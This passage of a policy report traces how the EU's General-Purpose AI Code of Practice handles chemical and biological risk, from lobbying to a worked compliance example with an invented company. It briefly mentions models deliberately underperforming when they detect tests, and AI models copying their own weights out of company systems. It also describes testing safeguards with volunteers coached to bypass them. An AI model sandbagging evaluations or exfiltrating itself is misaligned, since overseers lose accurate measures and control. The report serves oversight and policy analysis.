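| Unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) | 50% | 26% |

Opinions of audits were favourable for both risks, which fits the agreement between rights and safety campaigners. Opinions on capability restrictions differed much more between the two. A developer can try to stop a model from giving advice about pathogens, but there is no comparable capability to remove from a model that treats people unfairly.

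For CBRN risk, the respondents also expected checking a model and monitoring its use to be more effective than retraining it. Only half thought unlearning would be effective, and 46% thought training a model to be harmless would be. Unlearning is one of the measures that a developer could aim most directly at biological knowledge, so its low rating is a reason not to assume that the most specific measure is the best one.

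These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. They pool the answers of all 76 respondents, so a discrimination expert's answer on chemical risk counted as much as a chemical weapons expert's. One criterion for including a measure was that experts had already recommended it for similar risks, so a new panel of experts was likely to approve. The paper lists response bias as a possible problem, because people who believe in such measures may have been more willing to answer. Even if respondents' confidence in audits is well founded, it doesn't measure how many attacks audits would prevent.

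The survey's ranking of safety measures is more useful than its totals because respondents had little reason to overrate one measure relative to another. They ranked outside scrutiny near the top for very different risks.

### SaferAI on acceptable risk

SaferAI, a risk-management organisation founded in 2023, was more interested in how a company decides that a model is safe enough. Its founder, Siméon Campos, says it advises governments and companies and helped write the safety framework of the AI company G42. According to a funding page on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, SaferAI has several institutional and private funders from the AI safety field but cannot publish a detailed list of them.

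Henry Papadatos of SaferAI sent comments to the chairs during the drafting. Two days after the final text was published, he wrote in AI Frontiers that he welcomed the compulsory inclusion of CBRN risk and the rules on outside evaluators, but regretted that companies could still decide how much risk to accept. He argued that later rules should work towards explicit limits like those in aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

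Aviation has a long record of flights and crashes to check such a number against. There is no comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks, so a regulator would have to set the limit largely by judgement. Papadatos accepted that thresholds were hard to define for every risk while the practice was so new.

In an August talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said the Code allows a less exact approach, in which a company estimates risk as a range. It might, for example, put the chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people at between 1% and 10%. He suspected that some laboratories already made such estimates but kept them private for fear of the public's reaction.

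Campos also complained that companies referred vaguely to "bio threats" in their safety policies and almost never described the sequence of events they were worried about. Without that description, an outsider cannot tell whether a company has set its danger level sensibly, because a test suited to novices may miss the help that a model gives to experts. He expected the Code to make written scenarios more common.

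### The letter on a CBRN action plan

Biosecurity specialists made their clearest request about AI models in a different consultation, on the Commission's planned internal security strategy. In *Internal Security Strategy Consultation Feedback*, Acevedo-Rocha, Bächler and colleagues asked the Commission to write a new EU action plan on CBRN threats. The letter is undated, but the signatories cite research from 2025 and the Code's 2024 drafts, so they probably wrote it in early 2025.

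The 16 signatories included Laurent Bächler of the think tank Pour Demain and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who chaired a World Health Organization advisory group on the responsible use of the life sciences. Cassidy Nelson signed for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Sana Zakaria signed for RAND Europe. Others came from universities in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, and from a think tank in Norway.

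The signatories quoted a WHO committee's 2015 finding that a skilled technician or students in a simple laboratory could reassemble the smallpox virus if they had the right DNA. The main obstacle in that account is getting the DNA, and the signatories thought Europe controlled access to it poorly. The EU had no consistent requirement for companies to check orders for genetic material. Complete sequences of the most dangerous agents were regulated, but fragments usually escaped oversight.

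They thought AI made checks on materials more urgent because it was weakening the other obstacle to misuse, the need for expertise. They cited studies in which models came within a few percentage points of experts on several biological tasks and beat expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work. These results are better evidence of knowledge than of practical skill, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. But if knowledge is becoming easier to get, preventing misuse depends more on checks on materials.

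The signatories made three main recommendations for the plan:

- a permanent expert group inside the Commission to follow biosecurity threats;
- EU-wide standards for companies that make DNA to order, covering both who the customer is and what the sequence could be used for;
- mandatory outside assessments of CBRN capabilities, for general-purpose AI and for specialised models with systemic risk.

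The last of these is the most direct published request for the kind of duty the Code's chairs were then debating. It also covered specialised models, which were outside the chairs' remit.

Some signatories had a commercial interest in the DNA rules. James Diggans chaired the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose more than 40 member companies already screen orders voluntarily. A legal requirement would extend the cost of screening to competitors that do not screen. This does not make screening a bad idea, and most of the signatories had no such stake.

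The signatories treated the Code's CBRN entry as already achieved and did not ask the chairs to strengthen it. In their reference list, they wrongly credited the Code to the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. This error is weak evidence that the group as a whole was not following the drafting closely.

Five of the organisations behind the letter set out similar priorities in a joint briefing, *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, issued it with Pour Demain, RAND Europe, the Pandemic Action Network and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. They asked for the same permanent expert group, in almost the same words, and for oversight of DNA synthesis. They also wanted the EU to update its CBRN action plan and to make funding for research on dangerous pathogens conditional on biosecurity standards.

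On AI, the five groups focused on specialised biological tools. They wanted developers to carry out risk assessments for these tools, which they described as outside the scope of the AI Act. They did not ask for anything on the Code's duties for general-purpose models.

### What the groups may have changed

These documents give little reason to credit the groups with the CBRN entry, which goes back to recital 110. Leading developers also had their own policies on the subject, and Papadatos provides some indirect evidence of this. He listed cyber offence and manipulation as missing from Anthropic's policy and loss of control as missing from Meta's, but he did not mention a gap on chemical or biological weapons at either company.

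Marcus saw the same pattern in the third draft as a whole, which she wrote drew largely on companies' existing safety practices and voluntary international commitments. She thought the Code was therefore a useful compliance tool but did little to raise standards.

It is harder to explain why the chairs extended the entry in March 2025 from attacks to "attacks or accidents". The Centre for Future Generations and its partners also wrote in their joint briefing of dangerous agents escaping "either by accident or through weaponisation". But the briefing was not addressed to the chairs, and biosecurity specialists routinely treat accidents and attacks together. A specialist may well have suggested the change, but any competent adviser could have done so.

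The groups have a better case on outside evaluators. The survey recommended independent audits in November 2024. Marcus noted that the third draft, four months later, was stricter on this point than the second. Soder, Oueslati and WITNESS then asked for outside assessment by default. The final text, as Papadatos quotes it, requires signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators "in addition to internal model evaluations". WITNESS had attacked two exemptions. The first was for companies with their own expertise, which no longer seems to be enough. The second survived in some form, since Campos describes much lighter duties for a model that resembles one already shown to be safe.

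The groups made their requests before the changes, but this does not prove that the requests caused them. The chairs could have reached the same view on their own or heard it from participants who published nothing. There is still one reason to give the groups some credit. Soder and Oueslati called outside assessment probably the most contentious measure in the process and described mounting opposition from industry. If companies were pushing for a weaker rule and the chairs wrote a stronger one, arguments from outside the companies must have influenced the chairs.

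The final Code did not adopt the groups' position on acceptable risk. In the survey, 78% had favoured having a third party set red lines for CBRN risk, but the Code left companies to define their own.

The Code's demanding goal for protecting models against theft may have come from RAND, an American research institute. Campos thought the goal was in practice close to "security level three", meaning that no attacker short of a state should be able to steal a model, even with an employee's help. The term comes from a scale that RAND published in 2024, and Campos names RAND among the participants in the drafting. The survey is an unlikely source because its respondents had rated information security well below audits for CBRN risk.

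Comparing requests with drafts also misses influence exerted without a request. Campos said that few people understand the most advanced AI, and even fewer know how to manage its risks. The same small group included campaigners, researchers and drafters. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, came from GovAI, according to Campos, and so did one of the survey's authors. GovAI's ideas could have reached the Code through a drafter who already held them, without a submission or a campaign.

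## What industry opposed in the Code and what it accepted

Model providers fought hardest against compulsory outside evaluation, the measure that campaigners most wanted. They also objected to early reporting, detailed security rules and copyright duties. They said less about the list of risks, and the papers that Google and Microsoft circulated on the drafts do not mention CBRN risk.

Companies' replies to the chairs' surveys are confidential, but some of their papers are public because German law makes lobbyists disclose what they send to the federal government and parliament. The most detailed, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, contains comments on the second draft from a group of unnamed model providers. Google's German subsidiary sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft, according to *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle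 und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), an entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbyists. Microsoft's subsidiary sent papers on the second and third drafts to the economics ministry in February and April, according to its Lobbyregister entry.

### The list of risks

The providers' joint paper objected to one item on the compulsory list, large-scale discrimination. It argued that this risk was not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and depended heavily on how a business used the model. In March the chairs took discrimination off the compulsory list and gave much the same reason. They had already raised the idea as an open question in their feedback form, so it did not come from the providers alone.

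Microsoft then used the same argument against listing harmful manipulation as a risk. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it wrote that listed risks must be "specific, clear, and assessable at model level", and that manipulation usually emerges only once a model is part of a product. eco, a German association of about 1,000 internet companies, welcomed the shorter list in its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) but called the definition of manipulation too broad. The chairs kept manipulation on the list.

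No large model provider or trade association is known to have asked for the CBRN entry to be removed or narrowed. One may have done so, since providers also spoke to the chairs in closed workshops, and Google's register entry alone lists six submissions, one of them 102 pages long. Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models, did ask the chairs to take CBRN risk off the compulsory list.

Two other submissions could have narrowed the CBRN entry without mentioning it. One came from ACT, an association of app developers. In its answers to the European Commission's survey on the first draft, ACT asked for a list of foreseeable risks "reasonably related to the intended use cases". It saw no public interest in covering "hypothetical or unlikely edge use cases". Taken literally, ACT's request would have removed CBRN risk altogether, because no company intends its chatbot to help with nerve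 agents. ACT may not have been thinking of weapons, since many of its other answers are about costs for small firms.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, wanted companies' duties to focus on "known and observed risks". That focus would have made an AI-assisted epidemic a low priority. But in the same submission, the think tank asked the AI Office to follow internationally agreed risks, and the G7 had already included CBRN risk among those.

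In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, German industry asks the Commission to reduce the burden another way, by revising the thresholds for systemic risk. Raising the computing threshold would leave the CBRN entry unchanged, but fewer companies would have to apply it.

### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

One explanation for the lack of opposition is that leading companies were already assessing CBRN risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards. Their commitments did not list CBRN risk, but a ministerial statement at the summit mentioned models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons.

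By spring 2025 several companies had published thresholds for these weapons:

| Policy | Help for people with limited skills | Help for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Spreading known chemical and biological weapons of medium impact | Spreading or developing high-impact biological weapons |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Significantly helping people with a basic technical background to make and use CBRN weapons | Substantially improving the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states |
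| OpenAI, April 2025 | Helping novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Enabling experts to develop highly dangerous new threats |

All three policies cover both lower barriers and more harmful weapons. So when the chairs added greater impact to the CBRN entry in March 2025, they were mostly asking for what these companies already claimed to examine.

If existing policies explain the lack of opposition, companies are likely to have objected more to risks that their policies left out. Microsoft's position is consistent with this. It wanted manipulation removed from the list, and its February 2025 framework tracked CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, but not manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April. The joint paper and Microsoft's comments did not dispute the inclusion of CBRN risk, cyber offence or loss of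 control.

Recital 110 is a poorer explanation. It names CBRN risk, but it also names discrimination, which the providers opposed.

Industry may have accepted chemical and biological risk in the Code as much because it can be tested as because of existing company policies. An evaluator can question a model about pathogens before anyone builds a product on it, which meets Microsoft's demand for risks that companies can assess at model level. A company would also have found it awkward to argue in public against checking for biological weapons. The published papers do not contain enough evidence to separate these motives from the influence of existing policies.

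Companies also gave up little by accepting the entry as long as they set their own limits. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Google says that most of these levels define an important part of how much risk it accepts. The Code also lets companies define acceptable risk, and the dispute was over who else could check the results.

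### Outside evaluation

Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The chairs wanted to require them, and industry objected at every stage. In February 2025, Google told members of the German parliament in a one-page briefing, *AI Act Code of Practice*, that compulsory outside assessments contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. In March, CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, complained to Euronews (2025) of "burdensome external risk assessments". In May, EuroISPA (2025), the European association of internet providers, published a joint industry statement with the same objection.

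In their joint paper, the providers wanted outside assessment to be optional. The Code would encourage it only if a company lacked the necessary expertise or information and also could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. Their example of missing information was sensitive national security material needed for an assessment. Tests for weapons knowledge clearly fit that example, so CBRN risk would have been among the better candidates for outside help even under their proposal.

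The second draft gave evaluators "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings, and "grey-box" access, which reveals only part of those workings. The providers called this demand a "red line" and wanted to limit evaluators to an API, the interface through which customers send a model requests and receive answers.

This directly affects biological testing, because an evaluator limited to an API may be unable to get past a model's refusals. The providers replied that deeper access could create security weaknesses and conflict with the draft's own rules on protecting models. That is a real problem, although evaluators could work on the company's premises under supervision. The providers also asked that outside assessors not be able to publish their results. This request is harder to defend on security grounds, because a company could redact the dangerous details.

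Microsoft and eco also argued that the Code could not require external testing, because Recital 114 of the Act allows testing to be either internal or external. They were right that the Act does not make external testing compulsory. But Article 55 requires evaluation by state-of-the-art methods, and the chairs could reasonably decide that these now include external testing. The Code is also voluntary, so a company that disagreed could decline to sign it.

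Microsoft made a better, practical objection when it pointed out that few outside experts could assess these risks and that there was no agreed way to judge the quality of their tests. Soder and Oueslati expected a firm rule on outside assessment to ease the shortage of experts. eco argued that providers already had the expertise and an interest in reducing risks. But providers also have an interest in releasing models on time, which is the reason for outside assessment.

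### Reporting and security

The second draft would have required companies to repeat evaluations and check their compliance with their own frameworks every six months. Microsoft warned in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that this would divert safety engineers to "redundant documentation". The joint paper proposed new evaluations after material changes to a model instead of on fixed dates. This makes some sense for a model that never changes, but its risks can still grow if users find new ways around its safeguards or connect it to better tools.

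The third draft added an early report, due four weeks after a company notified the AI Office that a model fell in the upper tier. The report would have to describe the model's expected capabilities, its possible systemic risks and the company's plans for dealing with them. Microsoft objected that training would often still be under way, so the report would be incomplete and misleading. It would have been a poor guide to the finished model's capabilities, but it could have shown, while there was still time to add biological tests, whether the company had planned any.

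Microsoft also asked the chairs to drop reports on "near misses" and keep only those on confirmed serious incidents. As Microsoft said, it is unclear what counts as a near miss. But with biological weapons, a failed attempt may be the only warning before a successful one.

In their joint paper, the providers asked the chairs to delete the security measures for protecting stored model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They argued that intellectual property law already protects the weights. That law lets a company sue a thief it can identify, but it does little to prevent the theft. Microsoft made a more modest request, that the security measures set goals instead of giving detailed instructions and refer to established technical standards.

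### Copyright and the limits of the Act

Copyright had little to do with weapons, but it influenced who signed the Code. The joint paper objected to requirements to check whether other people's datasets were lawful, and argued that the draft would turn the AI Office into a copyright regulator. Google complained in its briefing about rights-holder opt-out systems that it considered impossible to implement.

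Companies argued that, on both copyright and outside evaluation, the chairs were adding duties that lawmakers had not agreed to. eco made this argument most clearly, writing that the Act already struck a democratically agreed balance and that any changes to it belonged in a legislative procedure. The argument is much weaker against the CBRN entry, because Article 56 expressly allows a code to identify types of systemic risk.

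### What changed between the drafts

| Text | Outside evaluation | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Independent experts involved before and after release; their qualifications left open | A safety framework and a report on each model, with encouragement to publish both |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Depends on a company's expertise and on evidence that its model adds no risk | A report at release, and six-monthly checks on compliance with the framework |
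| Third draft, March 2025 | Required before and after release, with exemptions | An additional report four weeks after notification, often before training ends |
| Final text, July 2025 | Required alongside internal tests, except for "similarly safe" models or if no qualified evaluator can be found | Model Report due at release; updates at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |

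Industry's clearest gain was the removal of the separate early report. The AI Office now receives its first full account of a model's biological capabilities around the time of release, when a company has the most reason to resist delay. The chairs also allowed companies to replace listed security measures with others that achieve the same aim, which is close to what Microsoft had requested. They dropped the copyright duty to seek information about datasets obtained from others.

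Companies gained less on outside evaluation, which stayed compulsory despite the exemptions.

It is harder to say whether lobbying produced these changes. CSIS put model providers at 4% of the participants in the opening plenary and expected their separate workshops to matter more than the main meetings. The requests came before the changes, but the chairs had their own reasons to shorten the text, and a voluntary code is of little use if the main companies refuse to sign it. CCIA Europe (2024) had warned in December that companies' adherence was "seriously at risk".

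The trade associations still objected to the final Code in July. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) said that it imposed a "disproportionate burden". Bitkom (2025), a German digital association, found it simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but objected to broad and vaguely worded duties to check for risks. That objection is easier to make about the open-ended search for other risks than about the four risks the Code names.

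### Washington and the call for a pause

The US government also opposed the Code. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to argue against adopting it in its existing form. But the Trump administration supported CBRN testing in its own AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for federal evaluations of the most advanced models for national security risks, including chemical and biological weapons.

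On 3 July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission to suspend important parts of the Act for two years. Suspending the rules for general-purpose models would have delayed the duty to assess CBRN risk along with the other duties, though the companies did not single out that risk. The Commission refused the next day.

Mistral signed that appeal and, a week later, said it would sign the Code. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued earlier that year that Europe's main problems were a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation.

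### Signatures and refusals

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatories on 1 August. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed with reservations, which Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025) lists as copyright, the exposure of trade secrets and delays in approval.

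Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July that the Code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would hold back AI development in Europe. Meta's own policy already had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so the CBRN entry is unlikely to be why the company refused.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but called other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. The chapter containing the CBRN duties was therefore the only one xAI was willing to accept.

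In January 2026 Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were still not on the European Commission's list of signatories, and Meta was still refusing to sign. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that in August Meta accepted a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. By early December 2026, no report had emerged that it had also signed the general-purpose Code. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite companies to sign again when it updates the text, according to its *General FAQ*.

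## What the final Code requires on chemical and biological risk

A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter must examine CBRN risk for each model, because that risk is on the compulsory list. Under the rest of the chapter, the company must work out how its model could contribute to harm, test the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and explain that decision to the AI Office. The chapter sets demanding standards for this work, but the company chooses the tests and decides how much risk to accept.

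*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the chapter into ten commitments, each made up of numbered measures, with the technical requirements in appendices. To illustrate the sequence, this section uses Tarnholm, an invented company that has signed the chapter and wants to release Heron, an invented language model in the Act's upper tier. All figures for Tarnholm and its models are also invented.

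### The framework

Tarnholm first needs a Safety and Security Framework, its written policy for handling systemic risks (Measure 1.1). It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that Heron is in the upper tier, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days (Measure 1.4). The framework must explain how Tarnholm will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable, and when it expects them to reach the next level of danger.

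METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published a sample framework based largely on the Code, with example wording and blank sections for a company to fill in.

The framework also has to show who is responsible for what (Commitment 8). The safest way for Tarnholm to meet this requirement is to assign monitoring of the risk work to an executive who does not run research or product development, so that the person checking the biology results does not have a launch that depends on them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats this division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

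### Identification, scenarios and background evidence

Identification is automatic for CBRN risk, because Measure 2.1 adds the four specified risks of Appendix 1.4 to whatever else a company finds. Tarnholm can go straight to writing scenarios of how the harm might come about (Measure 2.2). The Code leaves their number and detail to what is "appropriate". The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks, and greater impact as well as lower barriers, so Tarnholm writes three:

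- a person with little training uses Heron to attempt an attack;
- a trained scientist uses Heron to make an attack more harmful;
- a legitimate laboratory has an accident after following Heron's bad advice.

Tarnholm also gathers evidence that does not depend on Heron (Measure 3.1). It might review the scientific literature, interview specialists and check how much help competing models already give. The measure also lists reviewing training data as an option, but its example is checking for signs of tampering, not for dangerous biological content.

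### Testing the model

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It lists question sets, adversarial testing, studies of human uplift, and stand-ins for classified material as examples of methods, none of which is compulsory.

For the first scenario, Tarnholm chooses an uplift study. It recruits 200 volunteers with basic scientific training and randomly assigns half to work with Heron and half with only a search engine. Both groups attempt harmless laboratory-planning tasks that specialists chose as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The Heron group completes 52% of the tasks and the search-engine group 40%, a difference of 12 percentage points.

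This study doesn't cover the other two scenarios. For the second, Tarnholm might ask experienced scientists to attempt harder stand-in problems with and without the model. For the third, it could have laboratory safety specialists look for dangerous errors in Heron's advice.

Appendix 3 contains the more specific requirements, most of which are meant to stop a company from getting a reassuring result through weak testing.

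To count as rigorous under Appendix 3.1, results must be accurate in the test setting, provide evidence about behaviour outside it, and be reproducible by other researchers. The second requirement is the hardest for Tarnholm's study, and Tarnholm has to document how far the study's planning tasks differ from real laboratory work.

**Effort.** Testers must draw out the model's full capabilities, a process called elicitation (Appendix 3.2). They must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the scenario and give Heron the tools it is likely to have in real use. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test.

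**Expertise.** Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk (Appendix 3.4). Indications of suitable qualifications include a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, having designed a published evaluation method, three years' work in a directly relevant field, and publications.

**Access.** Testers need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what Heron can do. The Code requires access to the model's internal workings only "as appropriate", with precautions against theft. This is weaker than the second draft's requirement, but it does not restrict testers to the interface customers use.

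Samwald and colleagues say that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, including the time to design or adapt the tests, run them and analyse the results. A large uplift study could easily take longer.

Tarnholm must also bring in independent outside evaluators (Appendix 3.5). They need significant subject expertise, experience of testing models and secure ways of handling information. They must not depend on Tarnholm financially or operationally, so a small firm that earned most of its income from Tarnholm would be a doubtful choice. The evaluators get the same standard of access and time as the internal team, and Tarnholm may not store or analyse what happens in their test runs without the evaluators' express permission.

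The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on what should count as sufficient qualifications and independence.

### From test results to an estimate of risk

A 12-point gain on stand-in tasks measures capability, and Tarnholm still has to connect it to harm. Under Measure 3.3, it starts from its scenarios and models how the risk might materialize. It might ask how many people would try an attack, which steps they usually fail at, and whether Heron helps with those steps or only with easier ones.

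Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of both probability and severity. Tarnholm can express it in numbers, possibly as a range, or in words such as "unlikely" and "high impact". In AI Frontiers, Papadatos calls modelling and estimation a major advance, because companies had typically only compared test scores with capability thresholds. The advance is smaller if a company uses only words, because "unlikely" could mean one chance in 20 to Tarnholm and one in 10,000 to a competitor, and the AI Office would have to ask each company what it meant.

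### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 requires companies to define measurable risk tiers for CBRN and the other three specified risks. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies have more freedom over the risks they identify themselves, for which they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

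Tarnholm's tiers for the first scenario look like this:

| Tier | Gain for people with basic training | What Tarnholm requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10 points | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| 2 | 10 to under 30 points | Also filters on questions and answers, and monitoring of accounts |
| 3 | 30 points or more | No general release; access only for vetted users |

Tarnholm also needs a safety margin in case its tests don't bring out the model's full capabilities, the model later improves, or safeguards fail. It sets the margin at five points, so it places a model in tier 3 at 25 points instead of 30. Heron, which scored 12, is in tier 2. Tarnholm would need separate tiers for the help Heron gives trained scientists.

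Under Measure 4.2, Tarnholm may release the model, or continue to develop and use it, only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards, hold back or restrict the model as necessary, and then repeat the assessment. It must also act if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

### Safeguards and the protection of model weights

Commitment 5 lets Tarnholm choose its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Measure 5.1 lists examples, including cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, teaching it to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The safeguards must hold up against people who try to defeat them and suit the way Tarnholm releases the model. A filter on Tarnholm's servers, for example, would not cover copies of Heron that people download and run themselves.

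Appendix 3.3 therefore also requires tests of the safeguards. Tarnholm repeats its study with the filters on and with volunteers coached in known ways to get around them. The gain falls from 12 points to 3. How much testing is enough depends on how much the decision to release a model relies on the safeguards, and the decision to release Heron relies on them a good deal.

Commitment 6 covers theft of the model's weights. Tarnholm must set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out (Measure 6.1). These must include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. They must also include insiders, such as disgruntled employees, spies and AI models that copy themselves out of the company's systems.

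Appendix 4 lists the protections, including a register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, background checks and frequent break-in tests. Tarnholm may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective (Measure 6.2).

The security duties do not apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. However, the exemption refers to capabilities in general. A model could be weaker overall than a downloadable one but better at biology, and the chapter gives no method for comparing the two. Under the chapter's recitals, signatories are to interpret the measures in light of their purpose, so Tarnholm would be unwise to claim the exemption for such a model.

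### The Model Report

By the day it releases Heron, Tarnholm must give the AI Office a Model Report (Commitment 7). For CBRN risk, the most important contents are:

- a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail (Measure 7.2);
- the results of the evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one (Measure 7.3);
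- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the model at full capability, which for Heron means gains of 3 and 12 points (Measure 7.3);
- any available reports from the outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any (Measure 7.4).

The random samples are a useful check because a company can describe a weak test in impressive terms. A biologist at the AI Office could read five exchanges and judge whether the questions were good. The office can also ask for more samples.

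The chapter does not require Tarnholm to wait for approval before releasing the model. If the AI Office considers Tarnholm to be acting in good faith, the company may also send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version first (Measure 7.7). The interim version must contain the justification but can leave out the evaluation results and the samples. The office could therefore receive the evidence on biological risk three weeks after release.

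The Code allows only redactions that national security law requires. This exception matters little for most subjects, but it is most likely to affect tests for weapons knowledge, because a company may have developed those tests with its own government and have no right to share the details with the EU.

The public sees much less, because Tarnholm has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information (Measure 10.2). CSET criticised this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. There is a good reason to keep some biological results private, but not the tiers or the general type of test.

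### When a company can do without outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 allows two exceptions to outside evaluation. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Campos gives the example of a family of models of different sizes. If a company shows that the largest is safe and protects the smaller ones in similar ways, it can put most of its effort into the largest.

Heron can serve as the reference once it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report (Appendix 2.1). Suppose Tarnholm then wants to release two related models. Heron Mini is smaller and cheaper. Heron Lab is a version with extra training for pharmaceutical researchers. Their benchmark scores, in per cent, are:

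| Benchmark | Heron | Heron Mini | Heron Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 82 | 71 | 82 |
| Reasoning | 77 | 63 | 76 |
| Biology | 60 | 52 | 68 |
| Chemistry | 63 | 55 | 62 |

Under Appendix 2.2, no relevant score may exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin of error. Heron Mini meets this condition, but Heron Lab scores eight points higher in biology, and its slightly lower scores in reasoning and chemistry cannot make up for that. Tarnholm may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise risk, but that would be hard to argue for eight points in the subject that matters most, so Heron Lab needs outside evaluators.

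Tarnholm must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover test errors. If Heron Mini had scored 59 in biology, one point below Heron, on a test accurate only to within four points, it might actually be better than Heron, so a one-point difference would not be enough.

The scores are only one of three conditions. Tarnholm must also not foresee any materially different scenario for the new model or know of any other difference that could materially increase the risk. Suppose it sells access to Heron through its own servers but lets anyone download Heron Mini. Users could then remove Mini's safeguards, so Mini would probably fail these conditions despite its lower scores, unless Tarnholm could show that Mini without safeguards offers no more help than Heron with its filters on.

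The official text requires "relevant" benchmarks without saying which. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, has fuller wording, in which the benchmarks measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. Zacherl tells readers to treat any discrepancy with the official text as an error in the online edition, so the fuller wording has no authority. Still, a comparison of CBRN risk seems to need some biology or chemistry to be relevant.

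A company can also use a model released before 10 July 2025 as its reference, even if that model never went through the Code's assessment. The company must have sufficient information about the older model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exception is limited because it helps only models no more capable than those of mid-2025, and the most advanced models are now far more capable than that.

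The exception applies to each risk separately, so Heron Mini might qualify for it on CBRN risk and still need outside testing for cyber offence. If Heron later loses its status as a safe reference, Tarnholm has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped for Mini.

The other exception applies if Tarnholm cannot find a qualified evaluator. To use it, Tarnholm must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then count the lack of outside testing as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission in the Model Report.

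The timetable discourages companies from using this exception for convenience. The call for evaluators takes 20 business days and the tests another 20, which makes eight weeks. A company that starts looking a month before launch therefore leaves no time for the tests, and would struggle to claim that it searched early. The company again decides how much extra caution the missing evaluation calls for.

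### Monitoring and incidents after release

Tarnholm's duties continue after Heron is on the market. Measure 3.5 requires it to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The evaluators can publish their findings. Tarnholm can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days, but it can do so for longer if disclosure would materially increase the risk, as instructions for getting dangerous biological advice out of Heron clearly would.

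If Tarnholm plans to give Heron new tools that materially change what the model can do, Tarnholm must repeat the assessment and update the Model Report before the change reaches customers (Measure 7.6).

When something goes wrong, Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities:

| Type of harm | Deadline | Example with Heron |
|---|---|---|
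| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | A chemical attack planned with Heron's help permanently closes a water plant |
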